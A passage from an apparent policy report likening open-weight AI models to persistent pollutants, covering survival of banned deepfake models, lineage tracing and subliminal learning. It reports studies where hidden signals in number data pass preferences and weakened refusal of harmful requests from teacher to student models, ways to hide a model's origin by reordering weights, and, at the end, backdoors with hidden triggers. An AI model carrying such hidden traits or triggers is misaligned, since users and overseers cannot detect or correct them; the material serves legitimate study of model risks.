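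Civitai announced the ban shortly before deleting the models, and other users copied the files in the meantime. By July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* had traced more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Researchers at the University of Zurich had counted at least 50,000 deletions, so up to about a tenth of the deleted models were on that one site within roughly two months. The true survival rate is almost certainly higher, because this figure excludes copies on private disks and public copies that the reporter could not trace. Ease of access fell much more than survival, because the new copies had generic names and did not appear when someone searched Hugging Face for a celebrity.

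*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied image models tailored to harmful uses across eight sharing sites, one of which is an archive that lists models from the others. Of the 8,318 harmful models that the archive listed, 997 (12%) were no longer on Civitai but remained available through the archive. The 12% is not a survival rate, because it is a share of the models in the archive and leaves out every removed model that the archive missed. To calculate a survival rate, researchers would have to start with a full list of removed models and search for each one, which is closer to what 404 Media did with the Zurich list.

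People can react to a policy change within a day. Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, and nearly four-fifths of the harmful models that the archive added that month arrived the next day. A small number of people seem to do most of the preserving. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archived files to 424 Hugging Face accounts. A host that acted against those accounts could make the models considerably harder to get, though it could not erase private copies.

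### How use declines with age

Trišović's study gives the most direct evidence on how long people keep using language models. It covers 62 models and 108,514 papers that cite them. A classifier picked out the 22,504 papers that used a model in their research rather than only mentioning it. Trišović then fitted a curve to each model's yearly use. For 57 of the 62 models, use rose, peaked and fell.

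Models released in 2019 reached peak use after about four years, and those released in 2023 after about a year and a half. Lifespan, the time that use stays above half its peak, falls by 23% with each later year of release. If that rate held, a model released five years after another would last about a quarter as long.

Some of this decline could come from the choice of models. Trišović left out models that were still gaining users at the end of 2025 because they had no peak to measure, so her sample of recent releases favours models that peak early. But the trend weakened only modestly when she required a longer period of observation, so selection probably does not explain most of the decline.

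The shape of the fitted curve matters more to a regulator. Trišović used a parabola, which falls faster and faster after its peak. A parabola that takes two years to drop from its peak to half that height reaches zero about ten months later, whereas a chemical with a half-life of two years still has a quarter of its original quantity after four. The parabola is adequate for finding the peak and measuring the width of the hump. It cannot show whether a small group will still be using the model in ten years, and a small group may be enough to cause harm if the model is dangerous.

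Scientific papers also miss most model users, and download counts cover more of them. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that a model's cumulative downloads tend to rise steeply after launch and then level off, although the paths differed so much between models that its growth formula fitted them poorly. When the total levels off, fewer people are downloading the model, but those who already have it can run it for years without appearing in the count. Counts can also include automated downloads, so repeated downloads by one server may look like downloads by many people.

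### Products that depend on a model

A model can also stay in use because organisations have built it into their work and find it hard to replace, the problem behind Zittrain's comparison with asbestos. But users' dependence does little to keep a hosted model available. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology, of which 20,575 used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 72% of those 20,575 relied on at least one version that its provider had deprecated (marked for retirement), and 34% on at least one that the provider had shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used from the three companies had been shut down, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official service. These are minimum figures, because only 14% of the mentions of closed models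 gave an exact version.

Users of open weights can decide for themselves when to stop using them, and some may take a long time. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US House committee published a joint report on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees' chairmen compare the models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee called that equipment a threat in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

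*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says the report warns that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen's foreword is less definite. It applies "years" and "billions" to foreign technology in general, and says that replacing the AI models' derivatives can take "months of work". Both estimates could be right. Replacement might take months for a single product but years for a whole economy, because companies can rename a model, adapt it and pass it on inside other products without disclosing its origin. The chairmen want to restrict Chinese models, which gives them a reason to stress the consequences of delay, but a popular American model could become just as hard to replace.

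Companies can also come to depend on future versions of a model. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. A company that lost access to new versions could keep running its old copy, but it might have to find and fix flaws itself.

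Smalley lists an AI bill of materials among the report's recommendations. If this record named the models inside each product, a regulator could measure how long it takes to replace a model, from the decision to remove it until the last listed product stops using it. Without the record, the regulator would have trouble knowing when all products had stopped using the model.

### Measuring persistence under standard conditions

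Arguably, none of this is persistence in the sense used in chemical regulation. Half-life tests use standard conditions that another laboratory can reproduce, whereas a model's survival depends on demand, hosting sites and the law. Trišović's results support this view, since the year of release explained most of the variation in lifespan, and a model's size, design and openness explained little of the rest.

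Chemical half-lives vary with conditions too. D4 lasts far longer in sediment than in water, and temperature, sunlight and local microbes all affect how quickly substances break down. Regulators therefore set a separate limit for each medium. An AI screen could also specify conditions, for example by estimating how long a newcomer would need to find a working copy of a model 30 days after the main hosting sites had removed it.

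That makes the measurement well defined, but it cannot be used before release to predict how long a model will last, because the 30-day test can only be run on a public model. Results from earlier models are a poor guide because lifespans are shrinking so fast. Even a perfect forecast based on release year would give every model from that year the same expected lifespan, so it would not help a regulator choose between them.

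Unlike microbes, people also respond to attempts at removal. Civitai's announcement prompted users to save files they might otherwise have left alone, so the ban probably helped some of the models survive. A regulator could not correct for this by choosing test conditions more carefully, because its own decision would change those conditions.

Before release, a regulator can find out who will be able to end access to a model and how quickly. The time this takes, or recall time, would be a workable but blunt criterion, because practically every open-weight release would fail it. Unlike a chemical half-life, it would barely distinguish one downloadable model from another.

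### Obsolete models that still work

A released model keeps its abilities even after most users move on, usually within a few years. Obsolescence is therefore not equivalent to the breakdown of a chemical. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b, covering the practical knowledge and troubleshooting needed to work with dangerous biology. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the top models came within five points of the estimated level of human experts. Newer models have since overtaken gpt-oss-120b, but the same file would do about as well on that test today, and perhaps better with further training.

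Obsolescence helps more with some kinds of harm than others. In computer security, defenders repair the flaws that older models can find, so an old model gradually becomes less useful to attackers. Attackers also get better tools. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September 2026 an American developer judged a new downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu to be about as good at building complete software exploits as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A weaker model from 2025 now adds little marginal risk (risk beyond that of what is already available), but only because attackers can download a more dangerous one.

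Other harms require a fixed level of help. A model good enough to guide someone through making a known pathogen will still be good enough after better models appear, unless vaccines or other defences improve.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that the number of deepfake models on Hugging Face and Civitai rose sharply in August 2024, when the image model Flux came out, which suggests that many makers of these models switch to better tools when they can. But of the 22,135 harmful models with a named parent in Wang and colleagues' study, 4,812 (22%) came from the older 1.x and 2.x versions of Stable Diffusion. Many of these may date from before better parents existed, since the count includes models posted as early as October 2022. The count also does not show how many people still use them.

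Old models can also become easier to run as hardware improves and hobbyists compress popular models to fit smaller machines. Weights that needed a data-centre chip at release may later run on a home computer. The number of people able to use a model may therefore keep rising for years after demand for it starts to fall.

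## Spread: copying, variants and model families

The Stockholm Convention's screening criteria include long-range transport, the movement of a chemical to places far from where it was released. Distance matters little for a file that anyone can download from anywhere, so a closer counterpart is movement outside the terms of release. A copy may turn up on a site the developer did not choose, or someone may use all or part of the model for a purpose the developer ruled out.

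In 2023, Meta invited members of the AI community to request access to the weights of its first LLaMA model instead of posting them publicly. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that the model leaked about a week after the first requests. On 3 March someone posted it on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a form of file sharing in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so no single site can withdraw it. Meta's application process controlled who received the first copies but not what those people did with them, so a pre-release screen should also cover restricted releases if outsiders will hold the weights.

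### Five measures of spread

There is no standard set of measures for how far a model has spread. The five below are a proposal, based mostly on data that hosting sites and researchers already collect.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Requests for the file at a hosting site | Copies that people pass on elsewhere; whether anyone uses the file |
| Independent hosts | Separately controlled sites that offer a working copy | Torrents, private storage and copies under other names |
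| Derivatives | Models that name this one as a parent | Models whose makers do not declare a parent |
| Generations of descent | The longest chain from the original to a descendant | Everything beyond an undeclared link |
| Hardware needed | The cheapest machine that runs the model acceptably | Later compression; access through rented machines |

A developer can measure only the hardware requirement before release. The other four describe what people have already done with a model, so a reviewer would have to estimate them from earlier models.

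Download counts are the easiest measure of a model's spread to find, but also the easiest to misread. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 leading open language models by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Hugging Face counts any request to a model file's address as a download, so automated requests inflate the total.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's full records to remove some of this noise in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 of 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. For many of their rankings, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses.

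The one-year limit is reasonable for a study of popularity, but it excludes continued use of older models, which a regulator needs to see. It also fails when someone uploads an old model again. Two uploads of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, appear in the ranking of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, with 2.4% and 1.1% of downloads, because their new upload dates made them look like new models.

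The same ranking shows that models also spread through pages other than the original developer's. The most downloaded publisher was lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models for personal computers. It had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek. Longpre and colleagues sometimes count downloads of a derived version toward the model it came from, and a regulator assessing a parent model would want to do the same.

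Counts of derivatives depend on similar choices. Lambert and Brand exclude versions that people have only repackaged to run locally, since these would inflate a measure of how much developers build on a model. Those versions are important for a measure of reach, however. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) gives the example of a model with 7 billion weights, which takes up about 15 gigabytes at full precision and 4.4 gigabytes after compression. Many more people own a computer that can hold the smaller file.

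A model's size gives a rough idea, before release, of how widely it will spread. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. But when they compared large models with a download target for each size class, gpt-oss-120b reached roughly 17 to 20 times its target and DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short. Past popularity is also an unreliable guide, since the share of new derivatives based on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

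### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) provides the most detailed map of how models descend from one another. Laufer and colleagues collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, along with their model cards, the pages where developers describe them. A record can include a model's licence, supported languages, task and a tag naming its parent. They used the parent tags to build family trees, and noted whether each child was a fine-tune, an adapter, a compressed version or a merge.

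One family tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 descendants over five generations at the time of the snapshot. Five of its 18 children were fine-tunes, and the rest were compressed versions. Only two children, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, and one of them accounted for most of the later descendants. A reviewer who tested only IBM's file and its direct children would have missed most of this family.

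Across the whole site, however, the recorded trees are mostly shallow. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tune, 40,922 chains from grandparent to grandchild, and 10,965 chains that reach back one generation further. They left merges out of this count, so each fine-tune has only one parent. About 21% of these fine-tunes therefore have a recorded grandparent, and 6% have a recorded great-grandparent. A few families are nearly 40 generations deep.

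Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent models and the models derived from them in 320,065 cases, and found a difference in 14.98%, or about 48,000. Most of the changes were from licences with restrictions towards permissive ones. They ordered the 20 most common licences so that 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. Google's Gemma licence and several of Meta's Llama licences were near the start.

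The Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include the same agreement, and it forbids uses such as sexual chatbots. When the licence changes between parent and child models, the child most often has an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which lack these terms. The original obligations may still apply, but a user who reads only the child's page will not learn of them. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Some developers may instead have accepted a default or failed to check.

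Purpose and documentation change too. In 23% of cases the child has a different task from its parent, such as classifying text instead of generating it. Children tend to list fewer languages, usually keeping English. Their model cards are about half as long as their parents', and around 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording indicates automatic generation. A regulator who relied on model cards would therefore have less information with each generation, but more changes to check.

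Laufer and colleagues also compared the records of related models. Two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern, because siblings would differ by two sets of changes and a parent and child by only one, so developers seem to be making similar changes independently. If this also holds for behaviour, a regulator could learn something about many fine-tunes by testing a few typical ones. However, the comparison covers only descriptions, and shared templates could make two very different models look alike.

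All these figures depend on what developers declare. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name a parent. The figures also leave out models that companies store privately. The recorded trees therefore understate how far models have spread, and the missing branches may differ from the recorded ones, since someone who has broken a licence has a reason not to name the parent.

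### Finding a parent that nobody declared

Investigators can often recover a missing family link between models from their weights. *Witness Overlap* (2026) divides the problem into finding a model's family and then working out which members descend from which.

The first stage is possible because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, while models trained separately start from different random numbers. An investigator can treat the weights of two models as long lists of numbers, *A* and *B*, and calculate their cosine similarity:

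similarity = (*A* · *B*) / (|*A*| |*B*|)

The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir got 0.998 when they compared a compressed copy of the model Mistral-7B with the original, and 0.003 when they compared it with an unrelated model of the same shape.

Their tool, modelDNA, combines this measure with three others. It reads a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the whole file, which takes about two minutes. In a test on 13 models with documented parents, it chose the right parent every time, and it made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. This is a good result, but the test was small. A true false-match rate of nearly 3% could have produced no errors in 107 independent comparisons, and these were not independent. Hugging Face had 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, so a false-match rate of 0.1% per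 repository would mean 2,900 false matches.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can also estimate the proportions in which parent models were merged. Most merging methods take a weighted average of the parents' weights, so a sample of the merged weights is approximately the same weighted average of samples from the parents, and the tool can solve for the proportions. For one merge with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The investigator has to supply a list of possible parents, and the estimates are misleading if the list omits the true ones.

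Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its internal units. The model still behaves in the same way, but its weights no longer line up with the parent's. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid this problem by multiplying pairs of weight matrices. One matrix, *W*in, carries information into a set of hidden units, and another, *W*out, carries it out. Reordering the units changes both matrices but not their product, *M* = *W*out*W*in, because the product sums over all the units. Thakur and Khoury then remove a pattern that separately trained models also share:

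*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*) *I*

Here tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries of *M*, *d* is the number of rows, and *I* is the identity matrix. The remainder, *R*, is specific to a model and its relatives. On small test models, this method separated every descendant from every unrelated model. It also correctly classified ten public models with the Llama 2 architecture, three as related and seven as unrelated. It works only when both models have the same number of layers and the same width. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested a different weight-based method on more than 110 pairs of public models. The method could distinguish models with a shared parent from models in the same series and from models with separate origins.

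Thakur and Khoury's score is the same whichever model comes first, so it cannot show which is the parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) introduced a method, MoTHer, for inferring the direction from statistics of the weights, and used it to reconstruct a graph of more than 500 models. MoTHer did much worse on a harder test in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (Falk, Meynent and colleagues, 2025), which used sets of ten image models with 12 descendants each. Its F1 score, which combines the share of true links found with the share of reported links that are correct, was 0.82 when the descendants were successive stages of one training run, but zero when they differed in their training method.

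The method's accuracy in that last test was still 98.6%, but a program that always answered "no link" would have scored 99.3%. This is because only 120 of the about 16,800 possible parent-child links among the 130 models were real. A regulator choosing a lineage test should therefore ask how many real links it finds and how many false ones it reports.

*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for detecting whether one model descends from another, using the models' weights and their answers to test questions. For descendants of Llama 3.1, it found 97% of real relationships and wrongly reported 2% of unrelated pairs as related. For five other language model families, it found 98% or 99% of real relationships, with false reports for 1% to 3% of unrelated pairs.

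Even at these error rates, a wide search can produce more false matches than true ones. Suppose a regulator checks 100,000 models, of which 1,000 descend from a dangerous parent. At the Llama 3.1 rates, it would correctly flag 970 models and wrongly flag 1,980, so two-thirds of the flagged models would not be descendants. A match would therefore justify a closer look, but not automatic removal.

The evidence also weakens with each generation. In one of Shang and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, typical similarity scores were about 0.85 for a parent and child, 0.55 across two generations and 0.42 across three. Unrelated models generally scored below 0.2. Distillation breaks the link in the weights altogether, because the student can start from fresh weights. When Shang and colleagues distilled an image classifier into a different design, their detection rate fell from 99% to 76% for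 the best student and 36% for the worst.

Tracing a model's lineage is harder for an outsider who cannot see the weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities that a model assigns to given pieces of text. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and later descendants partly keep that increase. If one model shows the same increases as another plus one more, it is probably the other's child. The paper's main method identified the correct parent 74% of the time with the actual training examples and 56% with only similar ones, compared with 13% to 17% for guessing. The method also assumed that no member of the family was missing, which an investigator on Hugging Face could rarely guarantee.

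### When copies make more copies

The number of copies of a model can keep rising after its developer stops distributing it, because anyone who has a copy can make more. This differs from chemical pollution, where the amount in the environment can only fall once a factory stops emitting the chemical.

Let *R* now be the average number of new copies that people make from each copy before deleting it. (Epidemiologists use the same letter for the number of people each infected person infects.) If a developer releases *N* copies, the *n*th generation of copying has *N* × *R*ⁿ copies. The table compares a large release whose *R* is below 1 with a small release whose *R* is above 1. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real models.

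| Generation of copying | Large release, *R* = 0.8 | Small release, *R* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial release | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 10th | 107,000 | 619 |
| 23rd | 5,900 | 6,600 |
| 30th | 1,200 | 23,700 |
| 50th | 14 | 910,000 |

The small release overtakes the large one in the 23rd generation, even though it starts with one ten-thousandth as many copies. This matters for exemptions based on quantity, such as EPA's shorter review. A similar exemption for models shared with only a few outsiders might have covered LLaMA.

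Copying also changes the stock formula for chemicals. If people make *c* new copies per day from each existing copy, the stock changes at the rate d*S*/d*t* = *E* + *cS* − *kS*, where *E* is the number of new copies that the developer releases each day and *k* is the fraction that people delete. *R* equals *c*/*k*. If *R* is below 1, the stock settles at

*S* = (*E*/*k*) / (1 − *R*)

For a chemical, *R* is zero and the formula reduces to *E*/*k*. With an *R* of 0.5, copying doubles the final stock, and with an *R* of 0.9 it multiplies the stock by ten. If *R* is above 1, the stock has no stable level and grows even if the developer releases nothing more.

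A real model could not grow like this forever, because it would run out of people who want it. The ten largest families that Laufer and colleagues studied grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. *R* therefore falls as a model reaches most of its potential users or as better models appear.

An average can also hide large differences in how often people copy each copy. Suppose 1,000 people have a model and one of them posts it on a public site, where people download it 1,200 times. If nobody copies the other 999, *R* is 1.2. If the site had removed the public copy before anyone downloaded it, *R* would have been zero, at least until another holder posted the file.

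However, *R* would be hard to use as a numerical limit. Nobody can calculate it from download counts, because these record some of the copies people make but none of the copies they delete. *R* also depends on circumstances outside the file, so the same weights could have an *R* above 1 while a popular site hosts them and below 1 afterwards.

### Genetically modified plants

Models resemble organisms more than chemicals in that their copies make more copies. The EU already assesses genetically modified plants before anyone may grow them commercially. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) published guidance in 2010 on assessing their environmental risks. Its first four steps resemble those in the American Red Book, after which assessors consider ways to manage the risk and reach an overall evaluation.

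The first of the guidance's seven areas of concern covers the persistence and invasiveness of the plant "or its compatible relatives", including gene transfer between plants. PBT criteria have no equivalent. A chemical assessor looks at breakdown products, but a plant assessor must also ask whether the plant could multiply and whether its new trait could persist in a different plant. For a model, the equivalent questions are whether people will copy it and whether they will merge parts of it into other models. EFSA's second concern, gene transfer from plants to micro-organisms, is a little like distillation, which can carry a behaviour into a model that shares no weights with the original.

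EFSA also expects risk to depend on the case. The same plant might survive in one climate and die in another, so assessors consider the combination of the plant, its new trait and where it will be grown. Reviewers of a model could likewise consider how easy it is to fine-tune, which machines can run it and which existing models people could merge with it.

EFSA's *Guidance on the Post-Market Environmental Monitoring (PMEM) of genetically modified plants* (2011) covers two kinds of monitoring after a plant goes on the market. Case-specific monitoring follows up particular risks or uncertainties from the original assessment, while general surveillance looks for effects that nobody predicted. For an open model, case-specific monitoring might mean checking whether people remove a particular safeguard, and general surveillance might mean watching hosting sites for unexpected derivatives. Lineage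 tests could help with both, within the limits of their error rates.

The comparison with plants does not hold for how models spread. Plants make seeds and pollen without human help, and researchers can measure how many seeds a plant produces, how long they survive in soil and whether they tolerate frost. Model weights do not copy themselves, and a laboratory cannot measure people's demand for them by examining the file.

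Crops offer one closer parallel, since farmers save seed and trade it with one another. But predicting how they will do this requires knowledge of prices, habits and law as well as plant biology. Authorities that discover a problem can also inspect fields and order growers to destroy a crop, but they could not do the same for every private copy of a model.

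## Accumulation: traits that pass through models and training data

A model can influence later models through its output, even if nobody copies its weights. This is the closest AI counterpart to bioaccumulation.

### Uptake, magnification and presence

Chemical assessors distinguish between uptake from water, which the bioconcentration factor measures, and biomagnification up the food chain. A trace of a chemical in one seal's blood shows that the chemical reached the seal, but it is not evidence of either process.

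In AI, uptake occurs when a student model acquires a trait by training on a teacher model's output. Magnification occurs when the trait gets stronger with each new model trained on the previous one's output. Presence means only that someone has found the trait in a model, or found machine-written text in a dataset.

A regulator could measure uptake with a transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = (student − control student) / (teacher − unaltered teacher)

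Each term is the percentage of answers in which that model shows the trait. The control student gets the same training as the student, except that its data come from the unaltered teacher. Suppose a flaw appears in 50% of the altered teacher's answers and 10% of the unaltered teacher's. If it appears in 25% of the student's answers and 5% of the control student's, the ratio is (25 − 5)/(50 − 10), or 0.5.

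If each student goes on to teach another, small differences in the ratio matter a great deal. The table shows this for a trait that starts 20 percentage points above normal.

| Generation | Ratio of 0.5 | Ratio of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 20 points | 20 points |
| 1st student | 10 | 22 |
| 2nd | 5 | 24.2 |
| 3rd | 2.5 | 26.6 |
| 4th | 1.3 | 29.3 |
| 5th | 0.6 | 32.2 |

After five generations, a ratio of 0.5 leaves about 3% of the original rise, while a ratio of 1.1 increases it by about 60%.

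The table assumes a constant ratio. The ratio cannot stay above 1 forever, because no trait can appear in more than 100% of answers. It may also change when developers use different models, data or training methods, or when the trait gets weaker.

### Subliminal learning

In April 2026, *Nature* published experiments by Cloud, Le and colleagues in which one model picked up another's preferences from data consisting only of numbers. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the researchers instructed a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to have a favourite animal or tree and then had it produce the numbers. They filtered this data and trained a student model on it. When questioned, the student mentioned the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student whose teacher had no favourite.

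Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with harmful tendencies also produced harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' explanation of why the shared model matters. Giving the teacher a preference changes its weights slightly, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to imitate those numbers tends to change in the same direction as the teacher, and so acquires the preference too.

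The numbers may have no meaningful connection with owls. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Noise should have weakened the signal if it depended on meaningful associations, but the shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model from Google and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. A reviewer may therefore read such a dataset carefully and find nothing wrong with it.

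*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, September 2026) found that the effect is real but uneven. The researchers instructed teacher models to love a particular animal, actor or politician, had each write 30,000 number sequences, and trained student models on 10,000 that passed a filter. In the most striking case, a Qwen student answered "Donald Trump" about 78% of the time, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

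Other results were much weaker. Gemma students showed a smaller effect than Qwen students, and students based on Ministral showed almost none. Chess moves generally transmitted preferences less well than numbers did. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teachers' favorite animals, which included the elephant, the dog and the tiger.

The training also made the Qwen students less likely to give valid answers. In the animal tests, about half of their answers were valid, compared with 99% for the control students. Many of the invalid answers still expressed a preference, but in the wrong format, so an evaluator who counted only one-word answers could misjudge how much of the trait had passed on.

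Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell the panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50. The student evidently learned something that this classifier could not detect.

### How much passes on, and for how long

Nature Asia and van der Weijden and colleagues do not report how often the teachers showed each trait, so readers cannot calculate a transfer ratio from their figures. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) define and measure almost exactly this ratio in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, for a trait that matters more than a favourite animal. They weakened two teachers' tendency to refuse harmful requests, to five different degrees, and trained students only on the teachers' answers to harmless questions. They then tested all the models on 100 harmful requests.

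The most compromised Qwen teacher gave unsafe answers to 92% of the requests, up from 4%. Its student did so for 60%, compared with 6% for the control student. The student's 54-point difference from the control was 0.61 times the teacher's 88-point increase. At a milder setting, this ratio was 0.32. The Llama-2 students hardly changed until their teacher was badly compromised, and then the ratio was between 0.25 and 0.32. A regulator who ran this test only with a mildly compromised Llama-2 teacher would have concluded that the flaw did not pass to the student.

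The transfer ratio is unreliable when the teacher changes only slightly. At the mildest setting, the Qwen teacher's rate rose by one percentage point and the student's was one point above the control's, giving a meaningless ratio of 1. Any rule based on transfer ratios would need to specify a minimum rise in the teacher's rate.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested what happens to a trait over ten generations of models. They trained Qwen teachers to name the owl whenever asked to choose an animal. Each teacher wrote number sequences, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. That student then wrote the sequences used to train the next copy.

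The teachers named the owl in every answer. The first-generation students named it in 55.6% of answers and the tenth-generation students in 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 attempts. After the first generation the decline slowed, with each generation keeping an average of 86% of the previous generation's rate over the next four steps and 93% over the last five. If every generation had kept only 55.6%, the tenth would have named the owl in about 0.3% of answers, so a forecast from the first step would have been about 75 times too low.

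These chains probably show more persistence than usual, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three for the large share of the teacher's output that passed the filter. That share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% across eight teachers, even though all eight named the owl every time. In another chain, where most of the teacher's output failed the filter, the trait was not passed on.

The tenth-generation students also stopped naming the owl entirely when Vo and colleagues removed the model's default instructions. But the students' internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction. When the researchers added the difference in activity between a tenth-generation student and the original model to the original model's activity, the original model named the owl in about 19% of its answers, even without the default instructions. A behavioural test run under the wrong conditions can therefore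 miss a trait that the model still carries.

The trait weakened at almost every step, so none of this is magnification. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) looked for magnification directly in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery or superstitious optimism, and repeatedly trained new models on the output of earlier ones. This output could openly express the trait, unlike the numbers in subliminal learning.

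When each new model started from the original weights, traits mostly held steady or faded. A trait gained at least 15 points on a 100-point scale by the fourth generation or later in only 12 of 270 runs (about 4%) with free-form documents. The rare increases were fragile; in one set of runs with chat answers, adding two examples to the 24 that first taught the trait made it fade instead of grow. Models with stronger traits also tended to write worse, and one extremely "lucky" model answered mostly with strings of emojis.

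Traits did grow reliably under a different method, which trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. Each new model also kept its predecessor's weights, so the changes added up. When Roe and colleagues started each model from the original weights instead, the growth mostly disappeared. Growth therefore depended heavily on how developers trained later models, which no one can determine by testing the first model's file.

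### Teachers and students with different origins

Experiments with number sequences give some support to the idea that hidden traits pass only between copies of the same model, which would let a regulator limit its testing to one family. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million sequences from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

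Skills can follow the same pattern. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher had learned to count letters in words. A Qwen student trained on the teacher's answers to other questions reached 59.8% accuracy at letter counting in the more effective of two set-ups, a gain of 32.5 percentage points. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, about the same as its control, although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

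Tang and colleagues separated the effects of two things that related models share, their starting weights and the order of their training data. They used small Pythia and OLMo research models, some of which started from the same weights but saw their training data in a different order, while others saw the data in the same order but started from different weights. Each teacher had a favourite animal and wrote number sequences. The table shows how many students had a stronger preference than any control student, and the typical size of the increase among those students.

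| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither, but same design | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Some preference passed on in every case, so a shared base model is not necessary, though it made a very large difference. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models also needed long training that harmed the student's general use of language, which a commercial developer would probably notice.

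The advantage of a shared base was much less consistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. Before choosing each word, a language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and a teacher can pass on all of these probabilities instead of only its choice. When Tang and colleagues trained students this way, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired more of the preference from the different model than from a teacher made from its own base.

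Ordinary prose may also carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites experiments by Draganov and colleagues in which natural-language text passed traits from one family to another. A regulator therefore could not dismiss the risk just because the models likely to be trained on the data came from a different family.

### Hidden triggers

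Some of the most worrying traits stay hidden most of the time. A model with a backdoor, for example, behaves normally until a particular word or string appears in a request, then does something its user does not want. If backdoors passed easily from teacher to student, one compromised model could affect many others.

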